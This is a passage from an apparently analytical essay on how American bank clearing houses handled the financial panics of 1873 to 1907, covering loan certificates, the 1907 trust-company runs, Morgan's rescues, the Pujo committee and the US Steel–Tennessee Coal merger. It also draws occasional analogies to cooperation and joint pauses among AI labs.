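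Borrowers' names did not always stay secret. In November 1890 the *New York Times* named two banks that had taken out certificates. It also reported that some of the larger banks had a tacit understanding to borrow when they didn't need to, so that borrowing would not look like a sign of weakness. Moen and Tallman looked for this kind of coordination in the loan committee's records for five panics and found little sign of it. Some large banks borrowed heavily and others not at all. Members were required to accept certificates but not to borrow.

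The threat of expulsion backed all of this. The 1873 agreement said that any bank that declined to take part fully would be expelled. The threat was credible because the New York Clearing House had expelled six members and suspended two in its first six years, by Gorton's count from its minutes, though it also readmitted four. In May 1884 the members voted unanimously to suspend a bank that had stopped paying its depositors. This was probably the Marine National, which failed that day, so the vote doesn't prove that the members would have punished a sound bank that stopped paying depositors on its own.

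Any arrangement among labs for sharing, pausing or pooling would need a penalty for members that take the benefits but skip the obligations. Expulsion from an information-sharing group would be a much milder penalty than expulsion from a clearing house, because an expelled lab could still serve its customers the next day.

### Was the clearing house a lender?

Economic historians disagree about what the clearing house became in a panic. Gorton described the united banks as resembling a single firm, and Gorton and Tallman still hold a similar view. They argue that the members bound themselves into one institution by issuing certificates, because the certificates were ultimately a joint liability. Timberlake calls the clearing houses private lenders of last resort, which lend to banks in a panic when nobody else will. Timberlake argues that they issued certificates worth more than their reserves,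 much as a central bank creates money.

Hoag argues that the individual banks did the lending. In the example, Harbour owed North $0.8 million in cash that morning and North went without it. North had in effect lent Harbour the money, and North earned the interest. The clearing house kept none of that interest. It had nothing to lend, because it had no capital, set its dues to cover its expenses and paid out all the cash it received the same day. According to an 1893 *New York Times* editorial, creditor banks entered the certificates in their books as loans.

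There are objections to treating the certificates as loans from one bank to another. Unlike an ordinary lender, North could not refuse to take them, and every borrower paid the same rate, however weak it was. One member of the 1907 loan committee described the certificates as loans by the banks jointly, and Hoag admits to hesitating before contradicting someone so close to events. In a weaker version of the joint view, the clearing house was an intermediary that guaranteed the borrower's payments to the lender. The Metropolitan case counts heavily against this version, since the certificate holders were left waiting for payment.

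Hoag seems to be right about New York. The members were jointly liable for the certificates, but there is no evidence that they guaranteed each other's deposits or other debts, as the parts of a single firm would. Timberlake's description fits some smaller cities better, where clearing houses issued paper that the public used as money. Even so, Hoag's account perhaps understates what the clearing house did. A bank that asked its rivals for a loan during a panic would have revealed its weakness, and most of them would have refused. The compulsory rules and the shared guarantee made these loans possible.

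About a quarter of the banks that borrowed certificates in 1884 and 1893 were lending more than they borrowed, so a list of borrowers does not reliably show which banks were in trouble. A clearing house of the kind Hoag describes can only redistribute what its members already have. Moen and Tallman similarly note that the New York Clearing House, unlike a central bank, could not put cash into the market on its own initiative and had to wait for a bank to ask.

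### Why rivals accepted supervision

It seems odd that competing banks let each other's officers read their books. *The Joint Production of Confidence* (Gorton and Mullineaux, 1987) traces this to a change in the kind of money people used. Before the Civil War, people made many payments in notes printed by private banks. Brokers bought a doubtful bank's notes at a discount and newspapers printed the discounts, so a merchant in New York could look up how sound brokers considered a bank in Indiana.

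As deposits grew relative to notes, outsiders found it harder to judge a bank. A cheque is a claim on one person's account at one bank, so brokers could not make money by trading cheques, and bank shares traded too rarely to help much. Gorton and Mullineaux argue that the clearing houses filled the gap by monitoring their members and restraining their managers. This kept a dollar on deposit worth a dollar in coin. In panics, the clearing houses supervised members more closely and also issued loan certificates to share the risk.

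Each bank had its own reasons to cooperate. A member that took every other member's cheques at face value was giving them all credit each morning, so it would want somebody to inspect their books, and it could hardly ask for that while refusing inspection itself. Membership was also valuable because leaving under suspicion would signal to the whole city that something was wrong with the bank. One writer of the time thought leaving in this way was essentially the same as closing its doors.

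Clearing-house supervision was only partly voluntary. A healthy bank could weigh the nuisance of inspection against the benefits of membership, but a bank in difficulty had no real choice, because the rivals who inspected it could refuse its cheques the next morning.

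## When did the clearing houses contain a panic, and when did they fail?

The New York Clearing House could examine members and issue loan certificates in all five major panics between 1873 and 1907. It contained the panics of 1884 and 1890, meaning that the banks kept paying out cash and the trouble stayed small. In 1873, 1893 and 1907, the banks suspended payments.

The certificate totals in the table come from Moen and Tallman, who compiled them from the loan committee's minutes. Most of the dates come from the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale series of case studies on individual panics. The New York failures for 1893 and 1907 come from Tallman's *The Panic of 1907* (2012).

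| Panic | When members authorised certificates | Certificates issued | Reserve pooling | Suspension of payments | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | Two days after the bankers Jay Cooke & Co. failed | $25.8 million | Yes | Partial, from 24 September | Several prominent New York banks |
| 1884 | The day Metropolitan National Bank closed | $24.9 million | No | No | Marine National at once, Metropolitan later |
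| 1890 | The day the brokers Decker, Howell & Co. ran out of cash | $16.6 million | No | No | 18 nationwide, including one clearing house member |
| 1893 | By mid-June, over a month before suspension | $41.5 million | No | Yes | 503 nationwide, three in New York |
| 1907 | Four days after Knickerbocker Trust closed | $100.9 million | No | Yes, from 26 October | Fewer than 75 nationwide, 13 in New York |

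The failure counts are not strictly comparable, because those for 1873 and 1884 cover only New York. The panic of 1893 began in the interior of the country, where nearly all of its failures happened.

Banks borrowed more when they were in more trouble, so a large issue of certificates doesn't mean that the certificates worked badly. At their peak, certificates equalled 64% of the New York banks' cash in 1873, about 40% in 1893 and 1907, 32% in 1884 and 20% in 1890. Low cash reserves don't explain the failures either. The banks failed to contain the panic of 1907 even though they held cash worth 26% of their deposits beforehand, compared with 18% before the panic of 1890, which they contained.

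In both contained panics, the members voted for certificates on the day a large firm got into trouble. But these panics also had the smaller shocks, so the table alone cannot show that speed made the difference.

### 1890: a panic contained

New York was short of cash twice in 1890. In late summer, money flowed out of the city to pay for moving the harvest, as it did every year, while trouble in foreign markets pushed down the price of American securities. The US Treasury happened to have a surplus, and between 19 July and 1 November it spent $99 million buying back its own bonds, which put cash into the market. The economic historian Elmus Wicker considers these purchases the main reason no banks closed in August and September.

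The second shortage came in November, when the Treasury had little left to spend. On 7 November the Bank of England unexpectedly raised its interest rate after learning privately that the London bank Baring Brothers was in trouble. On 11 November the New York brokers Decker, Howell & Co. ran out of cash. They owed $1.4 million to the Bank of North America, a clearing house member, which left the bank $900,000 short at that day's clearing.

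The private banker J. P. Morgan gathered the heads of nine member banks, which agreed to lend the Bank of North America $100,000 each. Two other members lent $30,000 each to the small North River Bank. According to the New Bagehot Project, these loans got both banks through the day. The full membership met the same day and voted unanimously to issue certificates, and the Bank of North America used its first $900,000 in certificates to repay the nine lenders.

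To act this fast, the clearing house had to lend to banks before examining them. North River received $95,000 in certificates on 12 November and used part of them to repay its two lenders. Later that day, state examiners found the bank insolvent and it closed for good. By then the two lenders had exchanged their claims on North River for certificates that all the members guaranteed, so they no longer depended on North River for repayment. The clearing house examined the three banks it had helped first only after North River closed. It published a favourable verdict on the other two, and no other member failed.

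Historians disagree about how much credit the Treasury deserves. Moen and Tallman give it a large share, because its bond purchases were about six times the total issue of certificates. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervised national banks, wrote in 1891 that the underlying problem had been a lack of confidence more than a lack of money. The timing suggests that the credit should be shared. The Treasury's money probably prevented failures in the summer, but by 8 November the New York banks' cash had already fallen below the legal minimum. The syndicates and the certificates dealt with the emergency three days later.

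The panic of 1884 is a clearer test of the clearing house, because Treasury help hardly mattered. The Treasury Secretary offered to repay $10 million of government debt a month early, and the *New York Times* reported that traders were laughing at him, since there was no shortage of money. The clearing house had let Marine National fail after an examination uncovered wrongdoing. When Metropolitan National closed a week later, an overnight examination was favourable, and the bank reopened with certificates. Many members had large balances there, so they had a strong reason to save it. The New Bagehot Project reports that the Comptroller said the members' prompt action had an excellent effect throughout the country. Metropolitan went into liquidation that November, but by then the panic was over.

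### 1907: the trust companies outside

In mid-October 1907, F. Augustus Heinze tried to corner a copper company's stock by buying enough shares to control the price, but he failed. Depositors then ran on a group of New York banks that Heinze and his associate Charles Morse controlled, starting with Mercantile National Bank. Five of these banks belonged to the clearing house and held $56 million of the group's $71 million in deposits.

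The clearing house offered to help Mercantile if Heinze gave up control. Heinze and Morse resigned from their banking interests, and the clearing house put in new managers. Its first public statements were lukewarm. A representative said the help was temporary and the clearing house would not pay off Mercantile's depositors. On 21 October, after detailed examinations, the clearing house declared the member banks solvent, and the runs on them stopped.

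Depositors could hardly have worked this out. *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers in the Panic* (Moen and Rodgers, 2022) compares the August accounts of the five banks with those of other clearing house banks of similar size. Cash made up 13% of assets at the Heinze and Morse banks and 15% at the others. The suspect banks had more of their owners' money behind them, 23% against 17%. Published accounts did not show the quality of the loans, which an examiner could check.

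Knickerbocker Trust had no such examiner. Trust companies took deposits much as banks did, but they could also buy shares and property, which national banks could not legally do. They normally kept only about 5% of their deposits in cash, and by 1907 they held nearly a third of New York's deposits. The national banks thought the competition unfair. According to Tallman and Moen's *Private Sector Responses to the Panic of 1907*, the clearing house therefore required its trust company members to hold 10 to 15% in cash from June 1904, and they left. In Tallman's later account, the trusts declined an offer of membership in 1903. In both accounts they objected to the cash requirement, although national banks in the city had to hold 25%.

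Knickerbocker's president, Charles Barney, was an associate of Morse, and a run on the company had reportedly begun by 18 October. Knickerbocker was not a member of the clearing house, but a member bank, the National Bank of Commerce, cleared its cheques and lent it money to cover the withdrawals. Officers of both companies asked the clearing house to lend to Knickerbocker. The clearing house refused because it was keeping its resources for members.

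On 21 October Commerce announced that it would no longer clear Knickerbocker's cheques. It had a good reason to stop, since it would have had to wait in line with ordinary depositors if Knickerbocker failed. But depositors could infer that the bank closest to Knickerbocker no longer wanted the risk. Morgan had asked Benjamin Strong to check whether Knickerbocker was solvent. Strong could not finish before Knickerbocker opened the next morning, and Morgan decided not to commit any money. Knickerbocker paid out more than $6 million and closed at noon on 22 October.

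Knickerbocker reopened on 26 March 1908, solvent, after a period in receivership. The refusal therefore looks like a mistake, and Wicker thinks it probably explains why the panic became so severe. The reopening is weaker evidence that the company was solvent in October, because by March the markets had calmed and the receivers had had time to put its affairs in order. Still, Tallman finds no clear evidence that it was insolvent when it closed.

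Runs spread to other trust companies. Trusts and banks both lent heavily to stock traders through call loans, which the lender could demand back at any time. As lenders demanded their money back, the interest rate on these loans reached 100% on 24 October. The clearing house authorised certificates on 26 October, and the banks suspended payments the same day. Morgan had resisted issuing certificates earlier because he feared that depositors would take them as a sign of weakness.

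Between August and December the New York trusts lost over $200 million in deposits, more than 36% of their total, while deposits at the city's national banks rose by nearly $70 million. Some people have speculated that the banks started the panic to bring down their competitors. Morgan's son-in-law replied that no bank would risk it, for fear of bringing itself down too. Although he was not a neutral witness, his argument is fairly convincing against the charge that the banks started the panic, but less so against the possibility that they were slow to stop it.

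### Morgan's improvised rescues

The trust companies were outside the clearing house, so Morgan tried to get them to help each other. He formed a committee of five trust company executives to collect money, but few trusts would contribute. He then turned to the large national banks.

On 23 October Morgan organised aid for two trusts, Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust. He raised $25 million the next day to keep call loans available at the stock exchange, and $10 million more the day after. Later rescues provided $30 million for the City of New York, $25 million for the brokers Moore & Schley (in a deal that included US Steel's purchase of Tennessee Coal & Iron) and $6 million more for the trusts. Moen and Rodgers put the total at $96 million. Morgan contributed mainly by persuading other people to lend. His records show direct pledges of only about $1.5 million, although the newspapers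 thought he had contributed $50 million of his own capital.

Moen and Rodgers also asked how Morgan chose whom to help. They compared his decisions with his records of earlier syndicates, groups of investors that bought and resold new securities. Barney had organised one such syndicate for a salmon-canning company and had led the investors to expect a major competitor to join. The competitor stayed out and drove the company into bankruptcy, and Morgan lost $217,184 of the $500,000 he had pledged. In October 1907 Morgan refused even to meet Barney. The head of Trust Company of America, by contrast, had helped Morgan with a valuable railway deal, and Morgan helped his company after only a four-hour examination.

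Morgan's decisions fit his past dealings better than they fit the findings of his examining committees. But six applicants and one refusal are far too few to establish a cause. The refusal was also his first decision. By the time the next trusts asked for help, Morgan had seen what happened when Knickerbocker closed, and he might have helped them whatever he thought of their presidents.

In the same study, Moen and Rodgers look for a Morgan effect in the bond market. They compare weekly yields on 22 railway bonds from July 1907 to April 1908, some underwritten by Morgan's firm and the rest by other bankers. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. After the rescue announcements, yields rose by 0.16 percentage points on the riskier Morgan bonds and by 0.36 points on the riskier bonds of other bankers. Moen and Rodgers suggest that investors expected Morgan to rescue his own clients.

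This explanation is plausible, but the design can't rule out others. The riskier bonds in the comparison group already had higher yields, so they might have fallen further in any scare. The statistical model also treats all the announcements as a single event, although they included four by the clearing house, one by the Treasury and one by John D. Rockefeller. In the version of the test that measures the extra Morgan effect directly, the result is significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard.

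Even if Morgan chose well, the arrangement was fragile because it depended on one man's contacts. A sound company whose president had once cost him money had no other lender to ask.

### Were the outsiders the problem?

The best evidence comes from Chicago, where the larger trust companies were full members of the clearing house and three of the six men on its governing committee were trust company presidents. Tallman and Moen compare what happened to deposits there and in New York.

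| | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Large trust companies in the clearing house | No | Yes |
| Change in trust company deposits | Down more than 36% | Down 6% |
| Change in national bank deposits | Up about 6% | Down 7% |
| Failures | 13 institutions, including four trusts | None |

The deposit figures are not exactly comparable, because the Chicago ones cover only demand deposits, but the difference is very large. Depositors in Chicago treated trusts and banks alike, while those in New York moved money from trusts to banks.

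Comparing trusts with banks inside each city is better than comparing the cities. New York was more exposed to the stock market, but that was true of its banks as well as its trusts, so it can't easily explain why only the trusts lost deposits. But the New York trusts may have been riskier to begin with, since they stayed out of the clearing house to avoid holding more cash. The Heinze scandal was also centered in New York. And membership brought examination, emergency credit and a public sign of support all at once, so two cities aren't enough to show which of these reassured depositors.

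Chicago's earlier bank failures offer some limited evidence. When the Atlas National Bank failed in 1896, the clearing house members put up about $600,000 to pay its depositors. They left out an affiliated savings bank, which had the same directors and a good reputation. Depositors ran on it, and it was in receivership within a month. In December 1905 the members guaranteed the deposits of a chain of failing banks, over the objections of bankers who wanted to teach a lesson about unsound banking, and no runs followed. The clearing house then appointed a permanent examiner. By 1907 the clearing house knew the condition of Chicago's trusts, whereas Strong had tried to learn Knickerbocker's condition overnight.

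The best-supported explanation for what went wrong in New York in 1907 is that the clearing house left out the trust companies. An agreement among AI labs that left out a major developer could have a similar gap. Leaving out the trusts does not explain the panics of 1873 and 1893, which centred on national banks.

### Did the clearing house act too late?

In his 1910 history, Sprague called the delay in issuing certificates the New York Clearing House's most serious error of 1907. He thought issuing them promptly would have made Morgan's money pools unnecessary and let the banks avoid suspension. The earlier record offers some support for this view. The clearing house's manager said in 1884 that the banks had acted on the day of the trouble, whereas in 1873 they had "waited three days, until the crash came".

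Certificates could only settle debts between members, which weakens Sprague's argument. Tallman and Moen doubt that an earlier issue would have reached the trusts at all. Certificates did free members' cash, which they could have lent to the trusts, but the clearing house had just refused to lend to Knickerbocker in order to protect its members.

Chicago is also hard to reconcile with Sprague's view, because its clearing house authorised certificates only after learning that New York was about to, yet the city still fared better. So is 1893, when New York had been using certificates for more than a month and the banks suspended payments anyway. The delay in 1907 probably made a bad week worse, but earlier certificates would have been a poor substitute for helping the trusts.

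### Large banks, small banks and the end of pooling

Members also disagreed about who should bear the cost of a rescue. In 1873 a handful of large banks attracted country banks' deposits by paying interest on them, and these were the deposits that the country banks withdrew in the panic. The banks that paid no interest agreed to pool their cash because they expected the clearing house to ban such interest payments afterwards, but it never did.

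This quarrel explains the end of pooling better than it explains the later panics. The banks contained the panics of 1884 and 1890 without pooling, and in 1873 they pooled their cash and still suspended payments within days. Pooling may have prevented something worse in 1873. A statistical study by Anderson, Hachem and Zhang, summarised by the New Bagehot Project, found that banks that borrowed certificates and banks that did not had similar ratios of cash to deposits after that panic, and that these ratios were about the same as before it. So the clearing house had spread the available cash fairly well.

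By 1907 a few large banks dominated the city, and Tallman and Moen (2007) concluded in *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort* that these banks deliberately borrowed more than they needed in order to support the whole market. They matched the loan committee's daily records with the banks' accounts and found that the six largest national banks took $53 million of the $74 million in certificates that went to national banks, or about 72%, although they made only just over half of the loans. The six banks' cash fell by nearly $27 million between August and early December, and they increased their lending by more than $40 million. In a revised version of the paper, Tallman and Moen (2010) conceded that the banks' intentions were open to interpretation.

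Moen and Tallman's later study of all five panics points towards self-interest. They added up what each bank had paid and received at the clearing house from October to 9 November 1907. Banks that had paid out more, on balance, tended to have borrowed more certificates. The correlation was −0.55 or −0.7, depending on the starting date. It is negative because net payments count as negative balances. This fits the simple explanation that banks borrowed because they were short of cash.

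The correlation is inconclusive, however, because a bank that lent generously to stockbrokers would also have run up debts at the clearing house when the brokers used the money to pay customers of other banks. The earlier evidence of generosity is also limited because it measures the banks' loss of cash in early December, when imported gold had already replaced some of what they had paid out. Both studies describe who borrowed, but they can't show what would have happened if the large banks had borrowed less.

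The motive may matter less than it seems. The big banks held most of the country banks' deposits and had put nearly a third of their loans into the call market, so a general collapse would have hurt them badly. This gave them selfish reasons to support the market, but they had much weaker reasons to save a trust company that competed with them.

### Did the banks simply run out of money?

A clearing house could move cash between its members but could not create more. In 1873 the New York banks' holdings of legal tender fell from $33.8 million on 20 September to $5.8 million on 14 October. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the banking system had too little cash at the start of that panic to prevent every failure, even if the banks had shared it perfectly.

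In 1907 the extra cash came largely from abroad. Tallman and Moen describe certificates as bridge loans, which kept the banks going during the weeks it took to import gold. The price of currency in New York was still rising three weeks after the first certificates were issued, and in mid-November buyers paid a premium of up to 4% for cash. Conditions did not return to normal until January, after more than $100 million of gold had arrived.

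Between 19 October and the end of December, the New York banks received about $151 million from gold imports, the Treasury and new banknotes, but their reserves still fell by $24 million. About $175 million must therefore have gone out, much of it to country banks that were hoarding cash. No rule for sharing cash among New York's members could have produced that sum. Limited resources are a strong explanation for why the 1907 panic lasted so long, but a poor one for why it began, since Knickerbocker had about $49 million of deposits and Morgan soon raised nearly twice that sum for other borrowers.

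### Could the banks have avoided suspension?

Wicker argues that the New York Clearing House and its largest members had enough power to stop these panics, and that each full-scale panic was therefore a failure of the institution. Like Sprague, he thinks suspending cash payments was unnecessary and usually made the panic worse, because people rush to withdraw cash if they expect the banks to stop paying it.

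The figures for 1907 give some support to this argument. On 23 November, four weeks into the suspension, the New York banks still held $216 million in reserves, or about 20% of their deposits. This was $54 million below the legal requirement of 25%. A reserve is of little use to depositors if the bank stops paying them while it still holds so much.

The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, however, thought suspension was a reasonable way to limit the drain on reserves. Gorton and Tallman argue that it gave depositors time to change their minds. During suspension, certified cheques sold for cash at a discount, which showed how much people feared that the clearing house itself would fail. When the discount disappeared, confidence had returned. While cash was worth more than cheques, it was also profitable to bring in gold from Europe.

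The 20% figure is also less decisive than it looks, since suspending payments was part of the reason the banks had so much cash left. In Chicago, the First National Bank resumed some cash payments to its country correspondents after a few days of suspension. Reserves at the city's national banks fell below 18%, and confidence did not return. On 6 November the clearing house began issuing cheques that the public could use as money, which seems to have calmed the city. This one city's experience suggests that paying out some cash was not enough once the panic had spread, though it doesn't refute Wicker, who was thinking of an earlier and much larger effort.

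Wicker's argument is weakest for 1873, when the banks nearly ran out of cash even with a partial suspension. It is also doubtful for 1893, since the trouble was mostly in places that the New York clearing house did not supervise. It is strongest for 1907, when one loan to Knickerbocker before 22 October might have made suspension unnecessary.

### Conditions for success

The five panics and the comparison with Chicago support these conditions, though not equally well:

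- **The arrangement includes every firm whose failure could endanger the members.** This has the strongest support, from the contrast between trusts in New York and Chicago.
- **Somebody trusted already knows the condition of the firm in trouble.** Mercantile's examiners could reassure depositors, while Strong ran out of time at Knickerbocker.
- **Members can authorise help within a day.** Speed accompanied both successes, but in 1893 early certificates did not prevent suspension.
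- **Those who give help get something in return.** Certificates paid interest, and the banks used them in all five panics, whereas they gave up unpaid pooling after 1873.
- **Outside resources are available if the members' own run short.** The Treasury provided them in the summer of 1890, and imported gold did so in 1907.

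## What legal and antitrust questions did the bankers' cooperation raise?

The bankers' cooperation raised three separate legal questions. The first was whether banks could lawfully issue loan certificates and stop paying out cash. The second was whether the clearing houses restrained competition by controlling their members and shutting out other banks. The third was whether a crisis could excuse a merger, which arose when US Steel bought a competitor during the panic of 1907. Only the merger led to an antitrust ruling by the Supreme Court.

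### Were certificates and suspension lawful?

No federal statute authorised loan certificates. The banking laws let national banks count cash-backed clearing house certificates towards their legal reserves, but not loan certificates. In 1913, a U.S. House committee chaired by Arsène Pujo concluded that clearing houses had issued loan certificates "without authority of law" (*Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504*, usually called the Pujo report).

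People can usually make contracts that no statute mentions, so a lack of explicit authority did not by itself make the banks' arrangement illegal. The more serious objection was that the banks had created private money. Congress had put a 10% tax on private notes used as money, to reserve that business for the national banks. In New York, certificates passed only between clearing house members, so the banks could argue that the certificates weren't money. This argument was much weaker in cities where clearing houses issued paper that the public could spend. The tax would have cost more than a year's interest on a certificate at 6%, but the Pujo committee found that the clearing houses had not paid it.

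Courts considered the certificates when a borrowing bank failed and someone disputed its collateral. In *Philler v. Patterson* (1895), the Philadelphia clearing house committee sued to collect a promissory note it held as security. The signer, who had made out the note as a favour to a bank president, argued that the national banking laws gave the committee no right to sue, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Williams wrote that the 38 member banks had merely found a better way to do part of their own work, and that, as far as he knew, it had "nowhere been held that the method is illegal".

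This is the clearest ruling in the banks' favour, but it is narrow. Williams treated the certificates as a device for settling daily balances, although the banks' stated purposes in their 1873 agreement included helping merchants and manufacturers through the panic. He did not discuss the 10% tax or paper that the public used. A state court also could not settle the meaning of federal banking law for the rest of the country.

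The US Supreme Court ruled only on the collateral. In *Casey v. Schneider* (1877), it held that a New Orleans bank had validly pledged its securities to the clearing house's trustees by handing them over. In *Yardley v. Philler* (1897), the Philadelphia clearing house was holding $28,808.10 for the Keystone Bank when the bank failed, and it put the money towards the bank's certificate debt. Justice White's opinion for the Court found that this unlawfully favoured the clearing house over other creditors. Members could therefore rely on the securities a bank had pledged, but not on other money they held for it.

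Suspension of payments was harder to defend, because it broke the banks' contracts with their depositors. The authorities mostly tolerated it, probably because they had no better option. Closing every bank that had suspended would have shut most of the banks in the city and made depositors wait even longer for their money. This toleration got the banks through each panic but gave them no legal right to suspend payments in the next one.

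### What the Pujo committee found

The Pujo committee held hearings in 1912 and 1913 on whether a few financiers controlled the country's money and credit. Many large banks refused to answer its questions, and it never gained access to the national banks' books. Its findings on clearing houses are better supported than its other findings because they are based on the associations' own rules and the testimony of the bankers who ran them. But the committee's counsel asked very leading questions, and many of the bankers' admissions are one-word answers.

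The committee counted 242 clearing houses, all apparently unincorporated and with the same legal standing as private clubs. To join the one in New York, a bank needed at least $1 million of capital and the votes of three-quarters of the members, who were its competitors. A majority could expel it without appeal. Smaller banks had to clear their cheques through a member, which could drop them at any time. The clearing house's manager testified that even a rumour of a bank losing its clearing privileges was sure to cause a run.

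Two Brooklyn banks lost their access to clearing in October 1907. The president of the Oriental Bank, which cleared for them, testified that the clearing house committee had first agreed to let it keep clearing for them if each raised its balance there to $500,000. He thought one had done so and the other had come close. The committee told him to drop both anyway, and they closed within a day or two.

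Rivals also decided which banks received loan certificates and when those banks had to repay them. The Mechanics & Traders Bank borrowed $2.1 million in certificates in the 1907 panic, against collateral with a face value of $6.4 million. Two members of the committees that ruled on its application were officers of the Corn Exchange Bank, which had branches close to those of Mechanics & Traders in three parts of the city. In January 1908, the clearing house told Mechanics & Traders and three other banks to repay their certificates by a set date. Newspapers printed the notice, depositors ran on the banks, and all four closed.

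Mechanics & Traders repaid the clearing house in full within forty days, and the Corn Exchange Bank later took over at least one of its branches. The Pujo committee said it did not suspect the two officers of seeking an advantage. Hepburn of the Chase National Bank, a leading member of the clearing house committee, called the notice a mistake. Letting competitors judge each other is dangerous even when they act honestly, because the losing bank and the public can't easily tell a mistake from an attack. AI labs would face the same suspicion if rivals decided when one of them could resume training after a joint pause.

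### Fixed charges and the Sherman Act

The committee's antitrust case concerned charges for collecting out-of-town cheques rather than cooperation in panics. When a customer deposited a cheque drawn on a bank in another city, the customer's bank had to send it away and wait for the money. Some banks charged for this, and others did it free to attract business. By 1913, ninety-one clearing houses required their members to charge a uniform rate, with exceptions for certain places. The New York clearing house played no part in collecting these cheques, but it fined a member that broke the rule $5,000 for the first offence and could expel it for the second.

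The bankers replied that they had been losing money on the service. This is a weak defence of a common price, since any bank losing money could have started charging on its own. Frew, the chairman of New York's clearing house committee, said the rule had stopped competition that members considered ruinous, but admitted that the competition had not been ruinous to his own bank. The revenue figures were also unreliable. The clearing house's manager estimated that members earned $50 million from the charges, then cut this to $17 million the next day after speaking to Frew.

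A smaller number of clearing houses tried to fix the interest that members paid on deposits, a practice that the New York bankers themselves condemned. In Salt Lake City, the National Copper Bank refused to accept such a rule. The other members doubted that they could expel it, so they resigned and founded a new clearing house, leaving the National Copper Bank as the only member of the old one. The new association also regulated the price of chequebooks.

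The Sherman Act covers only trade between states or with foreign countries, so it was unclear how far it applied to banking. The committee argued by analogy from a 1910 Supreme Court ruling that a correspondence school teaching students in other states was engaged in interstate commerce. It reasoned that collecting a cheque from another state must also be interstate commerce, and that banks which agreed on a single price for doing so were restraining that commerce. It also argued that a national bank exceeded its charter when it let an outside body set its prices, and recommended that the Comptroller of the Currency threaten to have such banks' charters revoked.

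The reasoning seems sound enough, but it was a committee's opinion that no court had ruled on. The committee applied this reasoning to the cheque charges and did not argue that loan certificates or suspension broke the Sherman Act. It objected to the certificates because private rivals controlled them. Most of the bankers who testified accepted some outside control.

| Practice | Defence or concession at the hearings | Committee's recommendation |
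|---|---|---|
| New York's minimum capital for members | Frew personally favoured admitting every well-managed bank | Admit any sound bank |
| Expulsion without appeal | The manager said the clearing house had used its power with care, but accepted court review | Incorporate clearing houses and let courts review their decisions |
| Rivals' control of certificates | Certificates were the only remedy available without dangerous delay | Allow certificates between banks, with public officials reviewing decisions |
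| Inspection by the clearing house's own examiners | The Comptroller admitted that federal examinations were superficial | Have public examiners do the work at the banks' expense |
| Uniform charges for out-of-town cheques | Banks were losing money on the service | Forbid them |

The committee's recommendation to keep the inspections but take them out of rivals' hands would have changed the clearing houses most. New York's clearing house had a chief examiner and twelve assistants, while the Comptroller had two examiners for the city's national banks. The public and private examiners also exchanged the names of borrowers and the amounts they owed. The committee feared that this would give the few bankers in charge intimate knowledge of their competitors' business, though it found no proof that the examiners had passed such details on to them.

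### Tennessee Coal and the president's assurance

The merger question arose from one of J. P. Morgan's rescues. In early November 1907 the brokers Moore & Schley owed more than $35 million, partly secured by shares in the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company. Morgan and other bankers feared that the brokerage's failure would deepen the panic. US Steel, by far the country's largest steel producer, proposed to buy Tennessee Coal with its own bonds, which would be easier to borrow against than Tennessee Coal's shares.

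Elbert Gary and Henry Clay Frick of US Steel went to Washington to ask whether President Theodore Roosevelt would object to the purchase. Roosevelt described the meeting in a letter to his Attorney General dated 4 November, reprinted in The Public's *The President and the Steel Trust* (1909). The two men told him that an important firm, which they did not name, would fail that week without help. They said US Steel would gain little from the deal and would still have no more than 60% of the country's steel properties. Roosevelt replied that he could not advise them to go ahead, but "felt it no public duty of mine to interpose any objection".

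This fell well short of permission. Roosevelt didn't say that the purchase was legal or claim to bind the courts or a later president. By his own account, he had already sent the letter when the Attorney General advised him, and only orally, that there were no sufficient grounds to sue. Both sides did take care to leave a record. On 19 November, according to the archive's summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Elihu Root* (1907), Roosevelt agreed with Gary's recollection of the facts and sent the correspondence to the Attorney General to be filed.

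The assurance held while Roosevelt was in office. When the Senate asked in January 1909 why the government had not prosecuted, he took responsibility for "every detail" of the transaction and ordered the Attorney General not to explain why. Senator Culberson answered that "the law was violated just the same", regardless of what the president had hinted.

In October 1911, under President Taft, the government sued to break up US Steel. Most of the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America vs. United States Steel Corporation and Others* (1911) concerns the company's formation and its other acquisitions, but several pages attack the Tennessee purchase. The government alleged that Gary and Frick had told Roosevelt only part of the story:

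- Moore & Schley did not own a majority of Tennessee Coal's shares, as Roosevelt had understood.
- A loan of $6 million to $8 million would have dealt with the part of the firm's trouble that came from those shares.
- Tennessee Coal was becoming a serious competitor, and had recently won an order for 157,500 tons of rails at a higher price than the usual kind.
- US Steel later told its own shareholders that the property was very valuable.

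These are a prosecutor's allegations, and many of the facts were in doubt, according to the petition itself. Roosevelt testified that nobody had deceived him. Even so, the list shows how little an official can check in one meeting when the companies asking for help supply all the information.

The Supreme Court ruled for US Steel by four votes to three in *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920), with two justices taking no part. The majority held that the company was bigger than any one competitor but had never achieved a monopoly, and that size alone was not an offence. The company had fixed prices with its rivals for years, but had stopped nine months before the government sued. The dissenters thought the company had broken the law when it was formed and that no public policy could excuse this.

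The majority also wrote that Roosevelt's approval of the Tennessee purchase "did not make it legal" but "gives assurance of its legality". They thought it extreme to attribute unworthy motives to a company that had relieved an emergency. They then called the whole passage a "digression" and returned to how US Steel treated its competitors.

The assurance therefore had limited value. It let US Steel complete the purchase within days, and more than twelve years later it served as evidence of good faith. It did not prevent a lawsuit that lasted over eight years, and it is impossible to tell whether it changed the result, since the Court had other reasons for its decision. If an official told AI labs on a call that the government did not object to a joint pause, the labs would be in much the same position, and one vote might decide a closer case against them.

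US Steel also kept Tennessee Coal after the panic had passed, whereas banks retired their loan certificates. An informal assurance suits a short arrangement better than a permanent one, because the government has less time to change its mind.

### From improvisation to statute

Congress gave the banks a firmer legal basis for cooperating with the Aldrich–Vreeland Act of 1908, which closely followed the clearing houses' procedure. Ten or more national banks could form a currency association, and a member that needed cash pledged securities or commercial paper (short-term business debts) to it. The association then applied to the Comptroller of the Currency, who issued extra banknotes to the member. The banks paid a tax on these notes that rose the longer they stayed in circulation. This encouraged banks to retire the notes quickly, as interest had done with clearing house certificates.

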